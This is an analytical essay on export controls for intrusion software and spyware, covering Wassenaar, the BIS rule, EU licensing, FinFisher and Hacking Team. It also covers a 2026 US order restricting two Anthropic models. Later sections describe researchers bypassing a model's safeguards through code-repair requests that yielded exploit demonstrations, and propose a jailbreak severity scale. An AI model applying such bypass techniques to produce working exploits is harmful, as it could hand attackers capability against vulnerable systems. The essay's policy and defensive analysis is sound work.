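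The response firm also has to send material back, and ACE doesn't apply to exports under another country's law. Governments disagree about whether the intrusion software controls cover exploits. *Good Practice Guide on Applying Export Controls* (Bromley and Brockmann, 2026), written for SIPRI, reports that some governments treat them as covered. One official told Bromley and Brockmann that the controls cover exploits except those connected to vulnerability disclosure. Depending on its location, the firm might need a licence to return an exploit that it received without one.

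### What did critics still find unclear?

BIS received 12 comments on the interim rule, compared with hundreds on the 2015 proposal, which suggests that the changes addressed most of the earlier objections. The remaining objections were mainly about defensive work that isn't a response to a specific flaw or incident.

A couple of commenters thought the two definitions were too narrow, because researchers also share information to prevent attacks or to learn about them. BIS replied that most of this information was never controlled. Anyone may describe attackers' tactics, name products that seem to have a flaw or warn a company that someone may have broken into its network. This is a good answer for most of what defenders exchange, but it doesn't help people who swap unpublished details of how to build exploits, because BIS confirms that routine sharing for general research falls outside the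 exemption. Those people may still qualify under the rules for fundamental research if they intend to publish.

Training is harder to classify. Under the guidance, the exemptions can cover exercises that help people prevent attacks as well as respond to them. But a company can't use the exemptions to send attack tools to every private customer in China who wants to improve its security, because many of those customers aren't responsible for fixing flaws or handling incidents. An otherwise exempt course can also need a licence because of who attends. BIS gives the example of an American who trains a business partner's incident responders in a D:1 country and learns that a few local officials will attend.

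For penetration testers, the export rules depend largely on where the software is. BIS says that someone who tests a foreign client from a server in the United States isn't exporting anything. A tester who copies a controlled tool onto the client's network may be exporting it. A tester who takes it abroad on a laptop can usually rely on a separate exception for tools of the trade. The attack on the client's system could be identical in all three cases. BIS does not control port scanners or programs that find flaws without exploiting them.

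Companies and researchers told Bromley and Brockmann that they still didn't know how the controls apply when someone develops an exploit to test a client's security and no vulnerability disclosure follows. States also disagree about whether software has been exported when a customer uses it on a remote server without downloading it. One company that sells exploits said it had benefited from talking directly to its licensing officials. That helps a company that deals with them regularly, but is less useful to a tester who needs an answer within days.

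Another commenter warned that the rule on government recipients would discourage work with foreign researchers and bounty hunters, because companies would have to check each person's affiliations before talking to them. BIS accepted that exporters would sometimes have to check, but kept the rule because a Group D government could otherwise obtain the tools through a private intermediary. That risk is real, but the burden of checking falls on every company that wants to send such tools abroad, including those whose contacts have no government ties.

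The most lopsided disagreement was about cost. BIS estimated that the rule would lead to 170 more licence applications a year, for a total of $2,520 at 29.6 minutes each and $30 an hour. One commenter called this a gross underestimate because the rule was so complicated, and BIS answered that nobody had supplied a better figure.

Both sides had a point, because BIS had counted only the time needed to fill in applications. Working out whether an application is necessary probably costs more. BIS estimated that 1,010 exports a year under the new entries would qualify for ACE. If each took one hour of a lawyer's time at $300, the advice would cost $303,000, about 120 times the official estimate for the paperwork. The hour and the fee are assumptions, but even five minutes of advice per export at that rate would cost about ten times as much as the paperwork.

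Law firms also thought the rule was complicated. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Releases Interim Final Rule on Export Controls for Cybersecurity Items* describes considerable added complexity for the wider security community, and Goodwin's *Commerce to Impose Long-Anticipated Export Controls on Cybersecurity Items* (2021) lists system administrators and forensic specialists among those the rule might affect. Law firms benefit from rules that require lawyers, but the regulation supports their view. BIS reorganised ACE in 2022 to make it easier to follow. In August 2026 the introduction in eCFR still cited paragraph (c)(4) for the restriction on unauthorised use, although BIS had moved it to (c)(5).

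DLA Piper's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2021) goes further, arguing that ACE is so "highly fact-specific" that it is useful for only a narrow subset of exports. The description is fair, but the conclusion is doubtful because BIS expected only about 50 exports a year under the new entries to need a licence, and about 20 times as many to qualify for ACE. These figures are rough because BIS extrapolated them from trade in other goods, but they would have to be badly wrong for ACE to have little use.

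### How does the European test differ?

The European Union's 2021 dual-use regulation includes the Wassenaar entries and adds a test based on how a product may be used. Under Article 5, an exporter may need a licence for an unlisted surveillance product if it is specially designed to covertly monitor people through their data and someone may intend to use it for internal repression or serious violations of human rights or humanitarian law.

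ACE and Article 5 both depend on what the buyer will do, but they would treat some buyers differently. Suppose a foreign police force with a warrant wants to hack a suspect's phone. ACE would be unavailable because the owner hasn't agreed, so the American seller would need a licence. Article 5 would apply only if there were also a risk of repression or serious abuse. The American restriction would also cover a sale to a criminal gang planning to steal from a bank, but Article 5 would not, because theft is not repression.

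Article 5 is unlikely to affect incident responders, because few of their tools are designed for covert surveillance of people. It has apparently not affected anyone else either, since Bromley and Brockmann found no reports of a member state using it to require a licence, or of a company telling its government that it might need one. They suggest this may be because the article covers a product only if it both fits the definition of a surveillance item and carries a risk of abuse.

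## Did the controls curb the spyware trade or deter research?

There is little sign that the 2013 controls shrank the spyware trade, although they gave German prosecutors grounds to act against FinFisher. The controls led at least one large company to pull out of a security contest, but most other claims that they deterred research are predictions about the 2015 American proposal, which never took effect.

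### How many exports do governments refuse?

EU governments refuse few requests from companies to export surveillance technology. The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026) gives figures for "cyber-surveillance items", which include intrusion software and equipment for intercepting phone calls.

| Decisions by EU member states | 2023 | 2024 |
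|---|---|---|
| Licences issued | 330 | 293 |
| Licences refused | 20 | 13 |
| Share refused | 5.7% | 4.2% |

Only 18 of the 320 applications in 2024 were for intrusion software. The Commission publishes only a total for refusals, so the 13 refusals could include most of those 18 applications or none of them. The UK government's *Strategic export controls commentary* shows that officials refused about 5% of standard licences in 2025, but that figure covers every kind of controlled export, including weapons.

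A low refusal rate is also hard to interpret, because officials may be approving sales too readily or companies may not apply when they expect a refusal. Export destinations are more informative. For *Looking the Other Way* (2026), Human Rights Watch asked all 27 member states for their licensing data and obtained it from seven. France, Germany, Greece, Italy and Spain, which are among the largest exporters, refused or didn't answer.

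Bulgaria's data show exports of intrusion software, phone interception systems or both to Azerbaijan in 2022. Security researchers had already documented the Azerbaijani authorities using such tools against journalists. Poland licensed interception systems for Rwanda and told Human Rights Watch that its review had found no risk of abuse.

Human Rights Watch (2026) described Bulgarian licences that allowed one company, Circles, to sell surveillance products to 15 countries between 2018 and 2023, including Azerbaijan, Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates. The licences don't prove that Circles delivered anything, and its products may not fall under the intrusion software entries because they mostly intercept phone traffic. But a licensing requirement does little to prevent abuse if officials approve sales to governments known for spying on their critics. Bulgaria says it has "zero tolerance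 for abuses".

### Why did Italy give Hacking Team a licence for 46 countries?

Privacy International told BIS that Hacking Team had faced no export restrictions before the new controls, but its *Hacking Team's Global License Revoked by Italian Export Authorities* gives a more complicated history. After the group wrote to the Italian authorities in March 2014, they used a "catch-all" power, which lets a government require licences for items not on the control list. Hacking Team then needed approval for every export and warned friendly officials that this could destroy the company.

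In April 2015, soon after the EU-wide controls took effect, Italy gave Hacking Team a global licence, so the company no longer needed approval for each sale, though it still had to report its destinations. Help Net Security's *Hacking Team’s global export license revoked* lists Azerbaijan, Bahrain, Egypt and Ethiopia among the 46 countries covered. Hacking Team could therefore export more freely under the new controls than just before them.

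The leak of the company's documents that July made no apparent difference to the licence. Italy revoked it in 2016, for reasons that remain unclear. Some people linked the decision to the torture and killing of Giulio Regeni, an Italian student, in Egypt. The company would have to apply country by country, and its spokesman said it expected approvals, according to *Italy's Hacking Team has license to sell abroad curbed* (2016). Italy had the legal power to restrict these sales all along, so political pressure probably mattered more than the wording of the list.

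Hacking Team did cancel its contract with Sudan, but only after United Nations investigators who were monitoring an arms embargo began asking about it.

### How did FinFisher get around its licence requirement?

The German government said in June 2019 that it had issued no export permits for intrusion software since the licence requirement began in 2015, according to *Illegal Spyware Exports* by the German civil rights group GFF. Yet in the summer of 2017, FinSpy, a product of the Munich company FinFisher, appeared in Turkey on a fake version of an opposition campaign website. Technical analysis showed that FinFisher had produced that version of FinSpy after the requirement began.

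Munich prosecutors say the company agreed a contract worth €5.04 million with Turkey at the end of January 2015. WorldECR (2023) reports that they accuse its managers of routing the paperwork for such exports through a Bulgarian company, without a licence, while running the business from Munich. Export Compliance Daily (2023) adds that one of the Munich managers led the software's development team, with support from developers in Romania. Bulgaria was also in the EU, so actually moving the business there would not have removed the need for a licence.

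GFF and three other organisations filed a criminal complaint in July 2019. According to ECCHR, one of those organisations, the authorities searched FinFisher's offices in 2020 and later seized its accounts. The company filed for insolvency in March 2022 and stopped trading. In May 2023, prosecutors charged four managers with intentionally breaking the licensing rules.

Although charges do not prove guilt, this is the clearest case of the controls hurting a spyware company. It is a less encouraging example of routine enforcement, because the company collapsed more than seven years after the licence requirement began, and the investigation followed a complaint from campaigners and journalists rather than a discovery by the licensing office.

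### What happens when one country tightens its rules?

A spyware company can set up a subsidiary in a country with looser rules and sell from there. The subsidiary signs the contract and applies to its own government for any licence. The parent company may need permission to send its software to the subsidiary. Within the EU, however, most dual-use items can move between countries without a licence, although some surveillance items can't. Strict officials in one member state may therefore have little control over what leaves the EU through another.

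The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, mapped the spyware market from 1992 to 2024. Its *Country-based AI controls are failing. The spyware industry demonstrates why* (2026) reports that vendors systematically set up subsidiaries across borders to avoid restrictions. After export controls restricted QuaDream, an Israeli company, it opened a subsidiary outside Israel to reach European customers.

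Israel is not a member of the Wassenaar Arrangement, though it has its own export controls. Getting every country to join would not solve the problem, because each member decides which licences to issue.

Circles moved from Cyprus to Bulgaria, but that alone doesn't show it was escaping a licence requirement, since companies also move for lower taxes or cheaper staff. The allegations against FinFisher are stronger evidence of evasion because prosecutors say the managers meant the paperwork to mislead.

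### Did it help to name companies?

From 2021 the United States also targeted particular foreign companies. That November the Commerce Department added two Israeli spyware vendors, NSO Group and Candiru, to the Entity List. The listing made it harder for them to buy American technology, but NSO could still offer its Pegasus spyware to foreign police forces because the list does not restrict what a company sells.

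Other measures target individuals. In February 2024 the State Department announced that it could deny visas to people involved in the misuse of commercial spyware. That year the US government also sanctioned Tal Dillian, who co-founded Circles and later founded another spyware company, Intellexa. In February 2026 an Athens court convicted him over the use of Intellexa's spyware against journalists, politicians and others in Greece. He has indicated that he will appeal.

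The Atlantic Council argues that lists of company names quickly go out of date, because founders and staff who come under scrutiny often reappear at new companies. It wants governments to also track the people and investors behind these businesses. Visa bans and personal sanctions partly address this, since a person can't change identity as easily as a company can change its name.

Being listed seems to harm companies. Panagiotopoulos (2026), in *Can the Pall Mall Process Curb Spyware Abuse?*, reports concern that NSO might use an international initiative on spyware to repair its reputation and soften the effect of sanctions. A company would have little reason to try that if the sanctions didn't hurt it. This evidence is indirect, and it doesn't show that governments bought less spyware as a result.

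### The Pall Mall Process

Britain and France launched that initiative, the Pall Mall Process, in 2024. It covers "commercial cyber intrusion capabilities", which include spyware, software flaws for sale and hackers for hire. British intelligence estimates that about 100 countries have bought such capabilities.

In April 2025, the Pall Mall Process published a code for governments, which the UK government's *The Pall Mall Process Code of Practice for States* (2025) describes as "voluntary and non-binding". Twenty-seven countries have signed it. Guidelines for companies followed, and 14 governments, including Britain, France, Germany and the United States, endorsed them at a meeting on November 11, 2026. Martin (2026), in *Britain, France set out first guidelines for commercial hacking firms*, reports that 43 countries attended, so only about a third endorsed the guidelines.

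Under the guidelines, companies should vet customers, build in technical safeguards and stop sales and support when there is a credible risk of serious misuse. Companies face no penalties for ignoring them. Any pressure to comply is supposed to come from governments that buy the tools or license their export, so the guidelines depend partly on the same licensing offices that approved some of the sales described above.

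In *Industry guidelines for offensive cyber tools unveiled through international Pall Mall Process* (Starks, 2026), the rights group Access Now said campaigners had asked for more, including mandatory kill switches, which would let a vendor disable its product remotely. Allison Pytlak of the Stimson Center, a think tank, said there was no clear way to track what countries were doing to carry out either document. As of July, Israel and India, where some vendors are based, were not taking part.

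Alexandra Paulus, a researcher at the German Institute for International and Security Affairs, credits the process with starting new debates inside governments. But she thinks many governments are unlikely to accept any mechanism that would hold them to account, because they consider these tools important to national security.

It is too early to judge the company guidelines. The code for governments has had more time, and the early signs are poor. Cybersecurity Tech Accord's *International Cybersecurity Thermometer inches higher in 2026* cites a Ukrainian study that found little evidence that any signatory had changed its behaviour.

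### HP pulls out of a hacking contest

The best-documented case of the controls interfering with research is Mobile Pwn2Own, a contest in which researchers win money by hacking phones. Hewlett-Packard (HP) sponsored it through its Zero Day Initiative, which bought every flaw the contestants demonstrated and immediately sent the details to the product's maker. News emerged in September 2015 that HP would not take part in that November's contest in Tokyo.

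The problem was that details of each flaw had to pass from the contestant to HP and then to the manufacturer during the event, often across borders. Jewel Timpe, an HP manager, told Threatpost that "there was no clear path" to doing this easily and quickly under the rules. SC Media's *HP pulls sponsorship of hacking contest over Wassenaar Arrangement* repeats a report that HP had spent more than $1 million studying the changes, a figure Timpe would not confirm.

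This is fairly good evidence that rules already in force changed a company's behaviour. HP had sponsored a similar contest in Vancouver that spring and planned to return the next year. Timpe and the organiser, Dragos Ruiu, both said that Canada's version of the controls was much clearer than Japan's. Both countries had agreed to the same Wassenaar list, so the way Japan applied it was probably an important part of the problem. But HP made its decision around the time of the uproar over the American proposal, which may have made its lawyers more cautious.

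It is less clear how much research the withdrawal prevented. Ruiu (2015), in *PacSec (Tokyo Nov 11-12)*, called the contest the "first bona fide research casualty" of the new wording, but said it would still go ahead and asked for other sponsors. Contestants could still report the flaws they found to the manufacturers in other ways, although they might have earned less.

Help Net Security's *Pwn2Own 2015* reports that the organisers of the Vancouver contest had also warned entrants that exploits were export-controlled and advised them to consult lawyers. British officials and BIS took the view that exploits themselves were not controlled, so the warning may have been overcautious, but it could easily have put off a researcher who couldn't afford a lawyer.

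### Did the exemptions solve the problem?

The Zero Day Initiative was back in Tokyo by the autumn of 2017. Childs (2017), in *Welcome to Mobile Pwn2Own 2017*, announced more than $500,000 in prizes and expected the largest mobile contest so far. The return is hard to credit to the exemptions for disclosure and incident response, because Wassenaar members did not adopt those until December, about a month later. The initiative's new owner, Trend Micro, is a security company headquartered in Tokyo and may have found the Japanese rules easier to deal with.

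In the United States, complaints fell, with the 2021 rule drawing far fewer comments than the 2015 proposal. But the 2021 rule also had a broad licence exception, and some critics may have lost interest after six years, so it is hard to tell how much of the drop was due to the Wassenaar exemptions. The comments also reveal little about Japan or other member states. In 2026, some researchers told SIPRI that they still found the controls unclear.

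### What would have happened without the controls?

Nobody can observe the spyware sales or the research that would have taken place without the controls. The figure of 100 countries shows that the trade is large, but it might have been larger without the controls. A vendor that turns down a customer because it expects to be refused a licence doesn't appear in the licensing statistics. A researcher who decides not to email a foreign company usually leaves no record either. Public cases are also a skewed sample, because spyware companies hide their sales, while an organiser who loses a sponsor has good reason to complain publicly.

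Licensing creates records, which is a good argument for the controls regardless of the number of sales. Human Rights Watch could trace exports to Azerbaijan only because companies had needed Bulgaria's permission. The records would be more useful if the Commission published which items went to which countries, but it lists items and destinations separately. It told Human Rights Watch (2026) that fuller data might identify the exporters because there are so few of them.

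Licensing also gives prosecutors a relatively simple offence to prove. In the FinFisher case, the main question is whether the managers exported software without a licence. In France, a court indicted four executives of the company formerly called Amesys in 2021 for complicity in acts of torture, over surveillance technology that Libya and Egypt had used years earlier. To prove that charge, prosecutors must link the sale to what the customer did. The executives deny the charge, and the cases were still ongoing in 2026.

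Governments can get both benefits without licensing what researchers tell one another about flaws. The Bulgarian records and the German charges concern surveillance products, while HP had difficulty passing on details of flaws so that manufacturers could fix them. A control limited to products could therefore have still provided the records and the grounds for prosecution while causing HP much less trouble.

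## What happened when the United States put export controls on AI models in 2026?

On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, call this the first time the United States had applied export controls to an AI model rather than to the chips used to train one. The order lasted 18 days and led to several of the same problems as the 2013 controls on intrusion software. It also raised the new problem of whether a foreigner who uses a model over the internet is receiving an export.

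### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model, on Tuesday, June 9. It released Fable 5 to the public with strict safeguards. It gave Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, only to a small number of vetted organisations for defensive work, under a programme called Project Glasswing.

A week earlier, on June 2, the White House had issued an executive order that invited developers to show advanced models to the government for up to 30 days before release and expressly ruled out mandatory licensing. The law firm HSF Kramer reports that Anthropic gave the government a preview of its new model.

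The government then learned that Amazon researchers had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed a letter that required a licence for any export or transfer of the two models. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), another law firm's analysis, the requirement covered access by Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. HSF Kramer says the company had 90 minutes to comply.

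The order was aimed at foreigners, but Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans.

The controls also affected the people who build the models. Graylin and Rosenwasser argue that a ban on foreign nationals locks most engineers at American AI companies out of their own flagship models, because up to 70% of the technical staff at leading companies are foreign-born. That is probably an overstatement, since some of those engineers will have become citizens or permanent residents, and the usual rule on deemed exports doesn't apply to permanent residents. But locking out even a much smaller share would have been awkward for a company that urgently needed to repair its safeguards.

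On June 26 Lutnick sent a second letter exempting "certain trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. The requirement for Fable 5 stayed in place, so Mythos 5, the model with fewer safeguards, became available again first. The government could approve Mythos 5's users individually, but anyone could sign up for Fable 5. The approved organisations were all American and run and defend critical infrastructure. At the end of the month Anthropic was still negotiating access for its foreign partners.

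The government lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable 5 was back online the next day.

In 2026 the Commerce Department sent one company a letter that took effect immediately, and the objections came after the shutdown. By contrast, BIS had published its 2015 proposal on intrusion software for comment and dropped it before anyone had to comply.

### What had the Amazon researchers found?

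The reported bypass rested on requests to repair code. Whether that was dangerous depends on how much of the model's ability it opened up.

The government had some reason to worry. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share an underlying model, so a complete bypass of Fable 5's safeguards would have given the public something close to Mythos 5. Anthropic says that Mythos 5 finds and exploits software flaws better than any other model and better than all but the most skilled human experts. Mayer Brown, drawing on press reports, says officials had heard that the bypass gave access to those unrestricted abilities, including finding unknown flaws and writing working exploits. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* adds that officials worried about Chinese access to Mythos, and that a call from Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly helped set off the panic.

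Anthropic replied that the bypass gave users little new capability, because weaker models could do the same things. All eight other models it tested could produce the report's one demonstration of how to exploit a flaw. They included Claude Haiku 4.5 and Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model that a letter to an American company could not have restricted.

The best outside account comes from Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security and helped negotiate the Wassenaar exemptions. Anthropic privately sent her the Amazon paper and asked for her opinion. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she says the researchers used open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws.

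Anthropic's comparison is less conclusive than it looks because known and planted flaws are a fairly easy test, so it isn't surprising that weaker models passed it too. Their success shows that the paper had not demonstrated anything special, but not how Fable 5 would have done if someone had used the same bypass on code with a difficult, unknown flaw. The Amazon paper didn't show that either, as far as anyone outside has reported. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, said in Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* that nobody could hand Fable 5 the whole of Linux and ask for every security bug, and that Amazon had not claimed otherwise.

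Very few people could judge Moussouris's account of what the researchers did. Amazon, Anthropic and the government had the paper, and she wrote that she appeared to be the only outside expert who had read it. Stamos organised an open letter against the order, which more than 40 security leaders had signed by the first Sunday and nearly 150 a few days later. Moussouris acknowledged that her colleagues hadn't yet seen the paper, so their letter is good evidence of what defenders want from AI models but can't confirm her account.

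Anthropic had picked Moussouris, and she had spent years arguing against broad export controls, so she was not a neutral choice. But she had unusually relevant experience, and she sits on a Commerce Department technical advisory committee. According to Axios, the administration responded by calling her a "radical Democrat", which doesn't address any of her technical points.

### Can a model repair code without finding flaws?

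Moussouris mainly argued that nobody could remove the behaviour in the report without harming defence. A model has to find a flaw before it can repair it, and a good repair includes an explanation of the flaw and a way to confirm that it is gone. Attackers can use all of this too. She concluded that the requests had worked because they were defensive, and that blocking them would only weaken the model for defenders.

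The argument is strong for repair in general but weaker for the exploit demonstration, or proof of concept, because a company can allow patches and still block code that shows how to attack the unpatched version. Stamos told Axios that the proof of concept seemed to be what had alarmed the White House. He thought the more serious ability was turning proofs of concept into fully automated attacks, and that only the Mythos models could do this.

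Moussouris compared the order with the 2013 controls, which accidentally covered vulnerability disclosure and incident response. The comparison holds in one important respect, because the June 12 letter also covered defensive work. It had no exemption like the ones Wassenaar added in 2017, which let people explain a flaw to whoever will fix it, wherever they are. The letter applied to every foreign person for every purpose, so it restricted a German maintainer who wanted Fable 5's help with a patch as much as a foreign spy.

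How much defenders lost is unclear. Neither Moussouris's post nor the two Axios articles give an example of an investigation that stalled during the shutdown. Fable 5 was already refusing a lot of security work, and the open letter said the model's guardrails had become a "source of humor in the cyber community on launch day". Losing Mythos 5 probably hurt the few organisations that had it more than losing Fable 5 hurt other defenders.

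### Is using a model from abroad an export?

BIS can use an "is informed" letter to tell an individual company that it needs a licence for particular exports, even if the general rules don't require one. It had sent one to the chip designer Nvidia the year before. Mayer Brown says the Anthropic letter relied on two legal powers. One is in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is in BIS's own regulations and applies when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

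Lawyers at Mayer Brown found three things new in the letter.

First, the letter treated the model itself as a controlled item. A January 2025 rule had covered model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, but the Trump administration had decided not to enforce it. Export law defines technology as information required to develop, produce or use some other item, and the letter did not identify the item that Fable 5 or Mythos 5 was required for.

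The treatment of remote access was a bigger departure. Fable 5 users send text to Anthropic's computers and get text back, while the model's weights stay there. BIS had said in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Cloud companies rely on those opinions, which were still on BIS's website when the letter went out.

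Congress was also considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS power over remote access. Mayer Brown infers that legislators thought BIS didn't already have this power. The inference is reasonable, though legislatures sometimes pass laws to confirm a power that an agency already claims.

There is a sensible case for controlling certain answers that a model gives to remote users, because a spy who gets a working exploit from a model in California gains as much as one who gets it from a stolen copy of the model. Some of these answers, such as an explanation of how to build intrusion software, may already count as controlled technology, with exemptions for people who are repairing a flaw. But the letter covered all of a model's answers, so Anthropic would have needed a licence before a Canadian could use Fable 5 to proofread a contract.

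Finally, the letter's geographical reach was new. The rule on military intelligence names particular countries, and Mayer Brown accepts that the worry about them had a factual basis. But the firm found no precedent for using the rule to require a licence for every foreign person worldwide. A letter limited to the named countries would have been easier to defend in court, but Anthropic might still have had to shut the models down, because it had no more reliable way to identify Russian users than to identify foreign users in general.

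### The lawsuit that didn't settle it

Anthropic negotiated instead of suing, so the legal challenge came from a customer. The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026) reports that Legion LegalTech, a litigation technology company with staff in Canada, sued in federal court in Washington on June 23. According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026), Legion said it had a contractual right to use Fable 5, which was integral to its platform, and that the government had exceeded its powers under the Export Control Reform Act and other laws. The Next Web (2026) adds that Legion asked the judge to cancel the order and planned to seek an injunction.

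The government lifted the order a week later, and no court appears to have ruled on it. Courts usually dismiss a case once the order it challenges has been lifted, although a judge may let it continue if the government could easily do the same thing again.

So other companies still don't know whether the Commerce Department can do this, or what would prompt it to. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could publish a control in its temporary category for new technologies, with technical parameters for the models that concern it. Developers would then know in advance whether a model was covered, and defenders could point out mistakes in the wording, as they did in 2015.

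### What did it cost to get the models back?

After the Amazon report, Anthropic trained a stricter classifier. It blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but flags more harmless coding requests, and Anthropic gave no figure for the increase.

The new classifier probably did little for security, since Anthropic held that the technique had produced only routine defensive work. Anthropic also says that researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the safeguards from before and after the change and agreed that both sets were extraordinarily strong. If the old safeguards were already that strong, it's hard to see what the classifier added. The change was still worth it to Anthropic because otherwise nobody could have used the model.

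Moussouris correctly predicted that a fix would make the model less useful for ordinary repairs. She had also written that the behaviour could not "meaningfully be fixed", but the 99% figure shows that a company can block one known technique if it accepts the false positives. Three months later, though, Anthropic changed its policy and let anyone use Fable 5.1 to look for flaws in source code, which is most of what the Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to do.

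Anthropic also promised to give government officials earlier access to powerful new models and their safeguards, tell them about significant jailbreaks, share its reports on attackers before publishing them, and provide staff and computing power for joint research. In return, it asked for rules that apply equally to all developers and a "durable, transparent process" for government involvement in releases. In *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, Bove (2026) called the result a fragile truce.

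HSF Kramer noted that Anthropic updated its privacy policy during the shutdown so that it may collect users' citizenship and nationality. If Anthropic can check nationality, it could obey a similar order without cutting off Americans. That would reduce the harm, but it would also make such an order easier to issue, because fewer voters and companies would complain.

### How serious is a jailbreak?

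Anthropic partly blamed the trouble on the lack of an agreed way to describe how severe a jailbreak is. Without one, a government that hears of a bypass can't easily tell whether it is minor or urgent. In July Anthropic published a draft severity scale it was developing with partners including Microsoft, Google and Amazon, whose researchers had started the affair.

The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Assessors score a jailbreak on four axes and add up the scores. The last column of the table below shows what is publicly known about the Amazon finding on each axis.

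| Axis | What raises the score | The Amazon finding |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | The jailbreak takes attackers well beyond the tools they already have | No gain, if Anthropic's tests are right |
| Breadth | The same technique works on many targets and types of attack | It worked on several flaws |
| Ease of weaponisation | Turning the technique into an attack takes little effort or skill with AI models | It needed some manual work, according to Moussouris |
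| Discoverability | Attackers can easily learn the technique | Few people had read the paper |

Capability gain matters most, because a jailbreak that scores zero on it gets CJS-0, the lowest rating, whatever its other scores. On Anthropic's evidence, the finding that led the government to restrict two models worldwide would get that rating. Anthropic wrote the scale a few weeks after the order, so it had an obvious interest in that result.

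The principle is still a good one. In the company's Log4Shell example, a jailbreak that finds the flaw rates as serious in December 2021 but as CJS-0 today, because scanners now detect the flaw. Export law applies a cruder version of the principle by generally exempting published software, no matter what it can do.

Rating a jailbreak by what it adds to the tools already available can understate the danger when several companies advance together. Suppose three companies release equally capable models in the same month, and somebody finds a jailbreak for each. Every company could say that its jailbreak added nothing, because attackers could already use the other two models. Each rating would be correct under the rules, even though attackers would be much better off than a month before.

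Assessors may raise a rating above the calculated level but never lower it. They might raise it if the jailbreak had uncovered a critical flaw in widely used software, for example, or if the developer had no quick way to stop it. This rule is cautious, but none of the scale's four axes measures how much a fix would harm legitimate users. Two jailbreaks could both get CJS-1 even if one has a harmless fix and the other can be stopped only by blocking thousands of ordinary debugging requests. A company that used the scale to decide how urgently to act would still need another way to decide whether the fix was worth it.

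### China puts the line somewhere else

Chinese officials were soon considering controls of their own. *Beijing Grapples With Controlling Its Domestic AI Sector* (2026), from the Washington think tank FDD, cites a July 7 Reuters report that Beijing might restrict exports of Chinese models. On October 16, China's Ministry of Commerce published draft controls in Announcement No. 48, *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026). The draft would add 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to the country's list of prohibited and restricted exports. The public had until November 15 to comment.

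Two of the AI items concern hacking. China's Ministry of Commerce told journalists in *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026) that the draft would ban exports of technology that uses AI to generate and mutate malicious code. It would also restrict exports of technology for AI-assisted discovery of software flaws by requiring a licence. The ministry says most of the 40 items have specific technical parameters. One solar item, for example, covers polysilicon production lines with a capacity of at least 30,000 tonnes a year. In its answers, the ministry describes the two hacking items only by what the technology does.

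On remote access the draft is close to the opposite of the American letter.

| | US letter, June 2026 | Chinese draft, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What it covers | Two named models | 23 kinds of AI technology |
| Foreigners using a model remotely | Licence needed | Not an export of the model |
| Installing a restricted model abroad | Licence needed | Licence needed, automatic in lower-risk cases |
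| Time for objections before it applied | 90 minutes to comply | A month of consultation, with registration required at once |
| Allowance for defenders | Mythos 5 for trusted partners, after two weeks | None mentioned for the AI items |

The ministry's test is whether restricted technology moves from inside China to outside. A foreign customer who sends questions to a model in Shanghai doesn't receive the technology, but one who installs the model in Frankfurt does. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) also reports that the controls exclude remote access. The exclusion has some security logic, because a developer can monitor remote users and cut them off, but can't do either once a copy runs on someone else's machines.

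The same line is awkward for incident responders. Hugging Face ran a Chinese model on its own computers partly to keep stolen credentials inside the company. The draft makes it easiest to export the version that would have required Hugging Face to send those credentials to China.

The exemption for published technology would solve this in many cases. According to Xinhua's *China mulls banning, restricting export of some AI, biomedicine, photovoltaic technologies* (2026), the controls don't apply to AI technology that has already entered the public domain through open-source release or academic papers. That would exempt the model Hugging Face used. The ministry also promises automatic licences for companies that want to release AI technology as open source, which it says would require little more than filing a form. Presumably no licence would help with the prohibited item, which could cover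 some defensive work, since a security company may want to generate variants of known malware to check that its products detect them.

Although the list was not yet final, from October 16 exporters had to register before selling or licensing any of the 40 technologies to a foreign recipient, even if the deal was already under way. They had to give the recipient's details, the intended use and the expected price. EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) reports that the ministries had not issued a final list by October 22.

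The ministry's explanation of the AI items contains nothing like Wassenaar's exemptions for reporting flaws or responding to breaches. It does say that products made with a listed technology are not controlled, and a report on a flaw found by an AI tool might count as such a product. For restricted biomedical technology, the ministry promises automatic licences when exporters need to respond to a public health emergency or a humanitarian crisis. A similar promise for cyberattacks would let a Chinese company send a flaw-finding tool to a foreign victim without waiting for an ordinary licence.

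## How far does verifying the user solve the problem?

Under verified access, an AI company loosens its safeguards for users it has checked. This works fairly well for defenders who get approval before a breach, but it does much less for those who apply during one. Anthropic and OpenAI both run large programmes of this kind, and Google runs a narrower one.

### What does an identity check add?

Checking who sent a request gives a filter information that it can't get from the text. Suppose 10,000 people want help analysing an exploit, and 200 of them are attackers. A company that blocks any request with more than a 1% chance of misuse will block all 10,000, because the chance here is 2%.

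Now suppose the company offers verification, and 80% of the defenders and 5% of the attackers get through.

| Group | Defenders | Attackers | Share who are attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
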